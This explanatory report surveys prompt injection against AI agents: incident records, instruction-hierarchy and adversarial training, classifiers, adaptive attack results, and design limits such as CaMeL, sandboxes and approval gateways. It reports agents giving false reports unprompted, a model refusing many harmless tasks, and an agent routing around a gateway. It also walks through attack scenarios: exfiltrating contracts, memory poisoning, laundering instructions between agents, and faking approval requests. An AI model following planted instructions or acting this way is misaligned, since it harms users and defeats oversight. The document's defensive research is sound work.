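Public incident databases don't fill the gap. Microsoft counted 50 prompts from 31 companies, but the OECD database entry *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives the number of companies as more than 50. The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated, and the error probably comes from mixing up the two numbers. Pustozerova and colleagues use the same database for their chart of rising AI incidents, so the chart may partly reflect press coverage and errors like this one.

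Underreporting explains some gaps better than others, because a company could easily miss an agent that copied a few documents to a stranger but would probably notice a large payment that nobody had approved. It also can't explain why the web searches found so few serious attempts, since anyone can see the text on a public page. It seems most likely that, in 2026, criminals do use prompt injection, but not often, and that an unknown number of thefts through email and documents go unnoticed.

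### What an incident report should contain

Pustozerova and colleagues propose a standard list of things to record when someone compromises an agent. The list covers the whole sequence of events, since an agent may read a malicious document many steps before it does any damage. Investigators would need the agent's messages and reasoning, everything it read from or wrote to memory, and the source of any outside text.

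The list separates what an agent was able to do from what it did. A report would include the tools available to the agent and the ones it used, and the approvals its design required and the ones people gave. If several agents worked together, it would include their messages and who delegated the task to whom. It would also identify whose identity the agent used for each action.

In the inbox example, where a planted email makes an assistant hide a message about a deadline, these records would include the planted email, the call that marked the message as read and the user's original request. An investigator could then tell whether an outsider had caused the omission or the assistant had made a mistake.

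Keeping these records also creates risks. The proposed list includes login tokens, and full message histories will contain personal data and trade secrets, so attackers would have reason to steal the logs. An attacker might also cause an incident to force a company to disclose confidential information. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish between the evidence a company keeps and the smaller part it discloses. They want the stored records to be hard to tamper with, and public reports to use broad categories instead of written accounts.

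Companies may still prefer to keep incidents quiet. The researchers suggest a system for AI similar to the one in European aviation, where some reports are compulsory and others voluntary, the published versions leave out names, and the rules protect people who file reports from punishment. This would help with incidents that companies know about and would rather hide. It would not help with attacks they never notice, and detecting a hijacked agent automatically remains an unsolved problem.

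## Making the model harder to trick

Developers can train a model to fall for planted text less often, or run a second program alongside it to catch what it misses. OpenAI and Anthropic do both in their browser agents. Both methods help against attacks developers have already seen. It is harder to tell whether they help against an attacker who studies the defence first, and many published tests didn't include one.

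### Ranking instructions by their source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model should rank instructions by source. The developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's request, then text from tools. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits the higher ones. For example, a car-sales chatbot should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but it shouldn't agree to sell a car for $1.

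The researchers trained the model on a large set of example conversations. For instructions that fit together, they split up a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", put the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as it would answer the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. No software enforces the ranking, so it depends on the model's trained behavior. After training, GPT-3.5 Turbo was much better at keeping its standing instructions secret and resisted some kinds of attack absent from the training data, but it refused or ignored more harmless requests than before.

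*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the ranking more exactly. The model starts with every possible answer and goes through the instructions from highest rank to lowest. Each instruction narrows the set of acceptable answers, and if an instruction would leave none, the model ignores it. Taken literally, this rule would allow a planted request to forward an email, because it doesn't contradict a user's request for a summary. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem for web browsing by treating every instruction on a web page as one to ignore. That would be too strict for a coding agent, which has to follow the instruction files in its user's own projects.

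Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on simple tasks with rules that a short program could check, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model wrote messages that conflicted with the rules and revised them until they tricked the current version of GPT-5 Mini. The researchers also added tasks in which a password wasn't secret and refusing to reveal it counted as a failure. Without those tasks, the trained model's score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95% to 83%.

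*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes three ways a reasoning model can still go wrong. The model can overlook an instruction, rank the instructions wrongly, or decide correctly but then write an answer that departs from the decision. A model ranks instructions wrongly if it mistakes who wrote something, which is the confusion Ye and colleagues measured. When they reworded a set of attack texts to remove the characteristic style but keep the argument, the attacks' success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

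The order of the instructions matters too. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models harmless conflicting instructions, such as two different naming styles for the same data. The models followed the first instruction 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later messages, every Qwen model usually followed the later messages. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained to follow the ranking, usually followed the policy, so the training has an effect. By a keyword count, at most 3% of the replies mentioned a conflict, so users would rarely learn of one.

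### Training on known attacks

Adversarial training gives a model ordinary tasks with attacks planted in the material and rewards it for ignoring the attacks and finishing the tasks. This produces a new version of the model.

The usual failure, described by Ye and colleagues, is that the model learns to recognise the attacks in the collection instead of learning to ignore any command on a web page. A model that has learned only to recognise those attacks scores the same as one that ignores all such commands, until someone tests it with an unfamiliar attack.

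Developers therefore generate new attacks during training, as OpenAI did with its automated attacker for Atlas. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger version, in which an attacking model and several defending models train together. The attacker earns a reward when a valid attack works, and the defenders earn one for resisting it and completing their original task. With a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI trained it against several different defenders. The run used about as much computing power as OpenAI's largest training runs of this type.

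OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, but held back the strongest half of them and some whole types of task for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these held-back sets. These figures somewhat understate its resistance, because some of the tests contain errors that keep any model from scoring 100%. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the indirect injection competition, after a person corrected one grading error. Its measured resistance therefore depends heavily on which attacks are used.

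GPT-5.6 also resisted 96% of direct attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, compared with 5% for GPT-5.1. That is a large improvement on the weakness that Ye and colleagues studied. But GPT-Red wrote both the training and test attacks, so it's unclear whether GPT-5.6 can now tell where text comes from or has only learned to recognize GPT-Red's version of the attack.

### Screening with a separate classifier

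A classifier scores either the text an agent is about to read or the action it is about to take. If the score passes a threshold, the surrounding software can remove the text, block the action, warn the model or ask the user. Owners can add a classifier to an agent without retraining anything.

Classifiers miss attacks that contain nothing obviously harmful, such as a note that looks like routine office procedure. Lowering the threshold catches more of these but also flags more innocent text, and when attacks are rare, the false alarms can outnumber the attacks caught.

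Khodayari and colleagues found prompt injections on about eight in every million web pages. Suppose an agent reads a million such pages and its classifier catches seven of the eight injections. The number of false alarms depends on how often it wrongly flags a harmless page:

| Harmless pages wrongly flagged | False alarms | Real injections flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
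| 1% | 10,000 | 7 | 0.07% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7 | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 7 | 6.5% |

A classifier that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless pages would still flag 10,000 of them for every seven bad pages it catches, so more than 99.9% of its alarms would be false. If the agent blocks every flagged page, it loses those 10,000 useful pages. If it asks the user about each one instead, the user will soon approve everything without reading it.

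One way to limit the disruption from false alarms is to let the agent carry on after a warning, as in Anthropic's browser extension, where the classifiers that scan text only warn Claude. Another is to screen the agent's actions instead of the text it reads. An agent reads far more pages than it sends emails or payments, so there are fewer chances for a false alarm, but the classifier has to judge whether the user would have wanted the action.

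### *The Attacker Moves Second*

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025) describes attacks on 12 defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get prohibited content from a model. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team chose and adjusted its attacks for each defence, and the attacks then succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

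Some of the defences added reminders or markings to the model's input, and others trained the model on attacks prepared in advance. The rest used a classifier or ran a check that was supposedly hidden from the attacker.

The training defences did very badly. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% on a fixed test to 96%. The other two, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, failed every time.

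Nasr and colleagues tested most of the remaining defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. An automated attacker had up to 800 tries at each scenario:

| Defence | Type | Tasks completed without attacks (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Fixed attack succeeds (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Adaptive attack succeeds (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Adaptive attack succeeds (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
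| Spotlighting | marks text | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | classifier | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | classifier | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | classifier | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | classifier | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | hidden check | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

PIGuard protected Gemini best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. PromptGuard barely reduced the agent's usefulness, but it stopped almost no attacks. The choice of model also mattered a lot. GPT-5 Mini with no defence resisted adaptive attacks better than Gemini with any defence except PIGuard.

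The team also ran a competition with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated attacker tried, while the automated attacker succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans because it matches many people against one run of a program. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the automated attacker.

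Automated attackers have improved since then. GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human contestants had when OpenAI ran it on scenarios from the indirect injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The researchers add that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

### What a fair test needs

GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example of why a near-zero attack success rate can be worthless. The fixed AgentDojo attack never worked on it, with or without a defence. Someone could add a useless filter, run that test and truthfully report a 0% attack success rate, even though an adaptive attacker would have broken the undefended model in three-quarters of the scenarios.

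Fixed attacks also go out of date, as those in Anthropic's old browser test did. *PIArena* (2026) tested defences on several benchmarks and found that a defence that worked on one often failed on another. It says that testing only against fixed attacks gives "a false sense of security".

A fair test therefore needs an attacker who knows how the defence works and can change the attack after each failure. Guo and colleagues' trained GPT-5 Mini scored 100% on OpenAI's fixed injection test, up from 44%. They then paid people to attack the model and let them revise their attempts, and these attackers succeeded in 11.7% of tasks. The two tests used different tasks, but the second showed that a model with a perfect score on the first could still disobey the ranking.

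The tester also has to state the attacker's budget. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon withstood the first 150 tries in 87% of scenarios, but all 320 tries in only 66%. The attacker's ability also matters. The 87% comes from a test in which Argon attacked itself. When the attacker used any of three weaker Gemini models, Argon withstood 150 tries in every scenario. A defence that passes this year may fail next year simply because attackers have better models.

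Finally, the test has to measure lost usefulness, or a program that blocks everything would get the best score. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes comparing the tasks a defended agent completes with those an undefended one completes. It also proposes measuring how often the agent asks for approval and how much extra work the defence adds.

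Even a good test cannot prove that a defence is secure. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers try hard to break their own defences by hand before publishing them, and make it easy for others to try.

### The defenders' reply

Developers can accept all this and still argue that an imperfect defence is worth having, because one that makes an attack take 30 times as many attempts will deter many attackers.

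Some of the evidence for this comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*. In one scenario, 11.1% of people's submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking on. With MELON added, 0.4% did, so an attacker would need about 250 submissions on average instead of nine. MELON counts as broken because somebody got through, but most attackers would have given up. Other defences did worse. In the PromptGuard scenario, people succeeded more often against the defended Gemini 2.5 Flash than against the undefended one. They may have practised on one version and reused their attacks on the other.

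Guo and colleagues saw a steadier effect. Their training lowered the success rate per attempt from 1.5% to 0.4%, and a second model that checked the answers lowered it to 0.2%. People made more attempts per task against the trained model, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the lower rates. Users liked the trained model's answers a little less.

Failed attempts also give defenders time to notice an attack. An assistant that receives 250 strange emails may well become suspicious, as the email agent Fiu did. Attackers would rather practise in private, but *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that attacks developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. An attacker may therefore have to practise on the commercial model, where its provider can see the attempts. Even then, the best attacks in the study succeeded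 only about 5% of the time against GPT-5, compared with 45% against a small Qwen model.

Defences against familiar attacks may work against today's attackers. Most of the web injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected were copies of a few dozen templates. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that classifiers are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

The weakness of this argument is that a working attack only has to be found once. An attacker who has paid for 250 attempts can send the text that works to thousands of people, and transfer tests by Dziemian and colleagues suggest that it may work on other models too. Raising the cost therefore protects well against someone who wants one ordinary victim, but much less well when the target is valuable or the same attack works on many agents, unless the provider quickly spots and blocks it.

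### Does the 2025 conclusion still hold?

Later tests of the same defences gave similar but milder results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small Qwen model. On average, the best attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had done best against the fixed attacks, failed up to 50% of the time against the adaptive ones.

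Commercial models also failed against a persistent attacker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker that kept adapting for hundreds of rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret they held, the first two within ten rounds. Fiu's attackers, who mostly wrote only once, had no such success.

The newest models resist attacks much better, but none is safe. In OpenAI's test, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the figure probably understates the risk from unfamiliar attacks. But OpenAI had also switched off the product's other safeguards, which would probably stop some attacks in normal use. The GPT-Red researchers still write that "robustness remains far from solved".

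Google's results in November were worse. With the full 320 tries, the attacker broke Argon in 34% of scenarios, the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 90%, and three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, in 99% each. Kurakin and colleagues had also switched off the defences outside the model, and their attacker only had to trigger a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as getting an agent that is booking a tutoring session to record someone's blood pressure instead. This tests whether a model follows a stranger's instructions, not whether it recognises dangerous ones, so the same models would probably resist attempted theft more often.

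A smaller test in the same paper supports that. An attacker with 25 tries, using harmful goals from AgentDojo, succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outside defences on. In the main test, attacks on that model succeeded in 99% of scenarios. But the attacker in the smaller test was also weaker and had far fewer tries, so it's impossible to tell how much the outside defences contributed.

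The central finding from 2025 therefore still holds, since adaptive attackers get through every defence in these tests that depends on a model's judgement. But they no longer succeed 90% of the time or more against the best models. Argon's 34% came from a stronger attacker than any available in 2025, although the scenarios were different.

Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on hardening the model alone. In the April study where attackers extracted the secrets, one of the nine defences did hold, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks: ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it. Such code works well for a known secret because it can search for the exact text, but it can't determine whether the user wanted an email sent.

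## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Adaptive attackers still get past defences that depend on a model's judgement, so anyone who runs an agent has to assume some injections will succeed. The damage then depends on what the agent can do.

Suppose an email assistant can read a user's private mail and send messages, and the user asks it to tell a customer when an order will arrive. While searching the mailbox for the date, the assistant opens a message from a stranger that contains instructions to find the company's contracts and email them to an outside address. The theft works only if the message reaches the model, the model follows the instructions, and the assistant can both open the contracts and send them out.

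Training and classifiers try to stop an attack at the first two steps. According to The Decoder, Zenity distinguishes soft boundaries like these from hard ones. A hard boundary would be a login that doesn't allow the assistant to send mail at all.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: accessing private data, reading text from strangers, and communicating with the outside. Most agents need at least one of them to be useful. The email assistant gets all three from a single mailbox, which holds private messages, accepts mail from anyone, and can send mail out.

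Removing any one of the three abilities would protect the contracts. Willison thinks outside communication is usually the easiest to restrict, but it takes many forms. An agent that can load an image or show the user a link can leak data through the web address, as ChatGPT did in Zenity's attack with the shared document. Companies have usually responded to such attacks by closing the channel used. They can't do that for people who build their own agents from other people's tools, which is easy with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. GitHub's official tool for that standard had all three abilities by itself, because it could read strangers' bug reports, open private code and publish changes.

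The trifecta only describes theft. An attacker who wants the assistant to delete a message doesn't need to get anything out.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and covers deletion too. It lists three properties:

- [A] the agent processes input that may be hostile
- [B] it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- [C] it can change something or communicate externally

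Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these in one session, which lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context. An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised.

Meta applies the rule to an email bot much like the one above. One option is to let the bot read mail only from trusted senders, which keeps the stranger's message away from the model. But then it can't help new customers, and a trusted colleague may still forward something hostile. A second option is to run the bot without any private data, for instance in a test environment, but then it couldn't find the delivery date. A third is to let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. This stops the attack at its last step and inconveniences the user little here, because the customer is already in the address book.

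An agent can also change its configuration partway through a task. It might research something on the web without access to private data, then cut off its outside communication and open the company's files. It can't safely switch communication back on, because hostile text from the web may still be in its context along with the files.

Meta describes the rule as a supplement to ordinary security, and the rule doesn't cover false statements in the agent's answer. With the hidden deadline email, it would have kept the assistant from marking the message as read, but not from leaving the message out of the summary.

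### Separating reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so they describe six ways to build more limited ones.

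| Pattern | How it works | What the stranger's message could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | nothing, but the assistant can't write a reply from what it finds |
| Plan then execute | the model lists its tool calls before it reads any mail | alter what the assistant searches for or writes, and possibly to whom |
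| Map-reduce | a separate model reads each message and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | get itself put in the wrong category |
| Dual LLM | one model plans and has tools but never reads mail; another reads mail but has no tools | put false or private text into the reply |
| Code then execute | the planning model writes a complete program, which can call a model without tools to read mail | much the same as with a dual LLM |
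| Context minimisation | the software removes the user's request from the context once the model has chosen an action | as much as before, because this protects against hostile text in the request itself |

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) introduced the dual LLM, in which a planning model uses placeholders for text it isn't allowed to see. For example, the model can tell the software to send "draft 1" to the customer, and the software inserts the actual draft only when it sends the message.

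Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the plan-then-execute, dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns for an email assistant. They expect little loss of usefulness, because a stranger's email should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. But none of the three fully protects a user who asks the assistant to answer an attacker's message. The plan for that request legitimately includes searching the mailbox and replying to the sender. Without changing these planned actions, the attacker's text can change what the assistant searches for and make it send private data hidden in the reply, for example in characters that don't show on the screen.

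### CaMeL: a fixed plan and labelled data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, is the best-developed attempt to close that gap. Its name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", and it combines the dual LLM with rules about where data may go. It works like this:

1. The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no mail. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python.
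2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When a line requires someone to understand untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model that has no tools.
3. The interpreter attaches tags to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes an extension of the system, the tags record where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values keeps track of their tags.
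4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a security policy and allows or refuses the call.

In the email example, the program would find the order, have the second model extract the delivery date, and send the date to the customer. The planning model writes the whole program before the interpreter opens any mail, so the stranger's message can't add a line that sends the contracts elsewhere. The message might still trick the second model into returning part of a contract instead of a date. But the tag on that text would show that the customer isn't allowed to read it, so the policy could block the email.

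The recipient's address also needs a tag. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, discusses a request to find Bob's address in an email and send him a reminder. Someone could plant a false address in the email, and the original dual LLM design would use it. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from an email, so a policy can allow the message only if the address is already trusted, and otherwise require the user's approval.

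Under the guarantee defined in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), a fixed program that depends only on trusted information determines which tools the agent calls and in what order. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's branches runs but can't add a new one. This holds even if every attack on the second model succeeds, so it is a different kind of claim from a low attack success rate.

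The guarantee doesn't ensure that the answer is true. The stranger's message could contain a false delivery date that the assistant might pass on. The tags can also miss a leak. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a program that branches on an answer from the second model. If that model is hijacked, it can make its answer depend on a private note. Anyone who can observe which branch ran then learns something about the note, even though no tagged text was sent. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the existing interpreter misses some such dependencies.

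The protection for data also depends on how good the policies are, and someone has to write and maintain them. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, finds such rules hard to get right and is nervous about leaving them to ordinary users.

### The tasks that CaMeL loses

Peters-Gill and colleagues first showed that CaMeL can fail when several agents work together. One agent had access to a database of job applicants, another could send messages, and a third coordinated them. All three ran CaMeL. The user asked the agents to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack, but someone had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

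The first two agents to handle the text treated it as untrusted. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its written request to the messaging agent, which trusted the whole request as if it came from a user. The messaging agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added an email to its program. The researchers call this "boundary laundering". Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values separately, and the receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions.

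They then measured both security and usefulness on an adapted version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeed: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
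| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro needed the protection most, but with multi-CaMeL they lost about two-thirds of the tasks they could otherwise do. GPT-5.5 lost nearly a quarter of its tasks with no measured security benefit, since none of the attacks in this test worked on it even without multi-CaMeL. As Peters-Gill and colleagues point out, that result is weak evidence of how it would fare against attackers who adapt, and those attackers are the reason to want a guarantee.

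Claude Fable 5 scored low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps associating the test with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its score fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. But on separate industrial maintenance tasks it lost about 20 points, while GPT-5.5 lost 8, so using a strong model doesn't guarantee a small loss.

Most tasks failed because the plan was fixed too early. For example, if the email with the delivery date says only that the date is in an attached form, an ordinary assistant would open the form, but one that runs CaMeL can do so only if its plan already allowed for that. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add this to the tool descriptions. Given these results, the expectation that little usefulness would be lost seems optimistic, at least for models that plan badly.

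Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any data policies, so the zeros in the table show what the fixed plan achieves alone. Adding policies could make the agent less useful than it was in this test, because a policy that blocks suspicious recipients would sometimes block legitimate ones too. The test also isn't fully independent, since one of its authors, Ilia Shumailov, helped write the original CaMeL paper.

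Shumailov also worked on a version for agents that operate a screen, where the plan has to allow for pop-ups, login pages and anything else that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that these plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. With these plans, the strongest commercial models kept at most 57% of their normal performance. An attacker could still disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, so that the agent followed a branch of its own plan to a malicious site. Data policies are hard to apply here because the same click might close a notice or delete a file.

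### Permissions, keys and sandboxes

Simpler limits can prevent much of the harm. Under the rule of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task needs. An assistant that only summarises mail doesn't need permission to send or delete it. If its login only allows reading, the stranger's message can't make it email the contracts to anyone, even if the message completely misleads the model. Unlike most defences, this has no downside for the owner. Amazon's AgentCore shows the opposite choice, with default permissions so broad that one hijacked chatbot could read every other agent's conversations.

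Replying to the customer does require sending mail, so the owner could allow that for this one task and withdraw permission afterwards. Before the model reads any mail, the software can also switch off every tool the task doesn't need.

An attacker may prefer to steal the assistant's key and use it from another computer. A key that expires after a few minutes is less useful to a thief, and one that the model never sees is harder to steal. A credential broker is a separate program that holds the keys. The agent refers to a key by name, and the broker adds the real one only after approving the request. This would have blocked the first step of the AgentCore attack, in which the agent handed over its own credentials. A hijacked assistant could still misuse the mailbox through the broker, so the permissions still have to be narrow.

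A sandbox limits what a program can read, change or contact. If the stranger's message leads the assistant to run a program, a sandbox can protect the rest of the computer, but it has to cover every tool, which Antigravity's check did not. Owners often have to switch the sandbox on themselves. OpenClaw, for example, runs tool calls in a separate container for each session only if the owner chooses this, according to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*. OpenClaw's documentation warns that the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary".

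Restricting the network matters as much as restricting the files. OpenAI's Codex lets developers list the websites it may contact and the types of request it may send, but this list does not restrict email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, a prompt injection can still make the assistant send private data in a plausible message. The sandbox can detect that the assistant is contacting the mail server, but not whether the message contains a delivery date or a contract.

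Isolation also slows agents down somewhat. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, cites one system that separates an agent's add-ons from each other and takes less than 30% longer on most requests. Another system undid every risky action in its own tests by restoring the computer to an earlier state. This would recover a deleted file, but it can't take back an email that has already reached the attacker.

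### Memory labelled by source

The stranger's message might make a less obvious request than one for contracts, such as asking the assistant to remember that an outside address belongs to the company's accountant. Weeks later, when the user asks the assistant to send the accounts to the accountant, it could send them to that address even though the request contains no hostile text. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) describes this kind of stored data as a long-lived attack surface, and HiddenLayer, Zenity and the companies with "Summarize with AI" buttons have exploited it.

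One remedy is to store each note together with its source, as CaMeL does with values during a single task. The assistant could then use a note from the stranger's email as information, but not as an instruction or as proof that an address is trustworthy. Peters-Gill and colleagues recommend something similar for agents that keep their conversation history, because old exchanges may contain text from untrusted tools.

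Tests of this idea by itself are hard to find, and it is difficult to apply because agents tend to condense their notes. If a summary combines ten of the user's notes with one from a stranger, the safe choice is to label the whole summary as untrusted. After a few months, most of the memory might carry that label, and the agent could no longer rely on it for much. An owner can avoid some of this by keeping the user's instructions in a separate file that the agent can't change.

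### Authorisation on another machine

All these limits fail if a hijacked agent can change them. The one-click attack on OpenClaw turned off the confirmation requests and the sandbox before it ran any commands. In Kodathala's design, every tool call therefore needs approval from a gateway called aiAuthZ, which runs on a separate computer where the agent has no login.

The gateway first checks who is asking. Each user's software signs every message with that user's secret key. The signature covers the user, the session, the content, the time and a single-use number, so nobody can alter the message or send it again later. Each tool call must refer to the user's latest verified message. Text in an email that is written to look like a message from the owner has no such signature.

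The gateway then checks whether that user may take the action. Its rules can restrict tools by role, limit how often the agent uses them, and list the permitted files, websites and recipients. The agent can't read or change the rules, and the gateway forbids anything they don't cover.

With the gateway in place, none of Kodathala's eight attacks succeeded on any of the 15 models. The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds to make each decision. The attacks were bound to fail because the rules reserved the dangerous tools for the owner, and the gateway treated the person asking as someone else. Kodathala concedes this but stresses that the result is the same for every model, including those that are easy to fool.

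In a second test, on nine cases from *Agents of Chaos*, the full system, which also checks identity, blocked every attack, while rules about actions alone blocked four. The rules missed the five cases in which an impostor used a tool that the real owner was allowed to use. Kodathala wrote the rules-only version for the comparison, so this isn't a test of a competing product.

Checking identity doesn't help in the email example. The user did ask the assistant to write to a customer, and the assistant is still acting for that user when it follows the stranger's instructions. Only the list of permitted recipients could stop it from sending out the contracts.

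Kodathala tested such a list on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. The gateway blocked all seven malicious tool calls the models attempted, but no attack had fully succeeded without it either. Both models went from completing 100% of harmless tasks to 80%, because the list blocked one legitimate payment to someone new. The drop was that large only because the test was small, but first-time payments are common enough that real users would run into the same problem.

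An agent can also bypass the gateway. Kodathala tried two agent programs with their built-in tools still turned on, and the model used those instead. To prevent this, the owner has to turn those tools off or put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. Keeping all the keys on the gateway is safer still, because a tool that bypasses it then has no access to anything valuable.

### Asking the user first

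When a rule can't determine whether an action is safe, systems usually ask the user. Meta requires supervision for any agent with all three of its properties, and CaMeL can ask about an unknown recipient. Approval makes most sense for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as paying someone new, deleting mail permanently or giving another person access. For the email assistant, these would include sending a first message to an unfamiliar address or an attachment the user didn't ask for.

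Beurer-Kellner et al. advise against exempting messages to coworkers, even though these stay within the company. The stranger's message could make the assistant write to a coworker in the user's name and ask them to approve something or ignore an alarm.

But asking the user to approve every action doesn't work either. Suppose the assistant sends 40 emails every working day and a hostile message gets through once a year. The user would see about 10,000 requests for each one that mattered. People would stop reading them, as O'Reilly argued after the experiment with the fake OpenClaw skill. Even experts can miss an attack. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jetlagged.

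Companies have been making agents ask for approval less often. Willison reported in 2026 that Anthropic had made "auto mode", in which Claude Code makes fewer such requests, the default on several of its plans. This may be no less safe than making many requests that nobody reads, but it means the remaining limits on what the agent can do have to be effective.

A more serious problem is that an attacker who hijacks the model can falsify the approval request if the model writes it. The user might approve "send the delivery date to the customer" while the tool call also attaches a contract. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* gave false reports even when nobody had told them to. The software around the model should therefore write the request from the tool call, showing the real address, the full text and every attachment.

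An approval request can mislead the user even when it is accurate. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a careful user would miss data hidden in invisible characters, and that an attacker could probably disguise a harmful command as a harmless one. Users can also check a draft more closely at a desk than when a voice assistant reads it aloud. CaMeL's tags could help by letting the system warn the user that part of a message came from a confidential contract, which is much more informative than asking again whether to send it.

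### What users have to give up

Hard limits remove features people want, as OpenAI acknowledged when it launched Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the mode as an optional setting that restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages. It also switches off agent mode, Deep Research, file downloads, images in answers and live connections to other services. Each of these could carry data out of a conversation.

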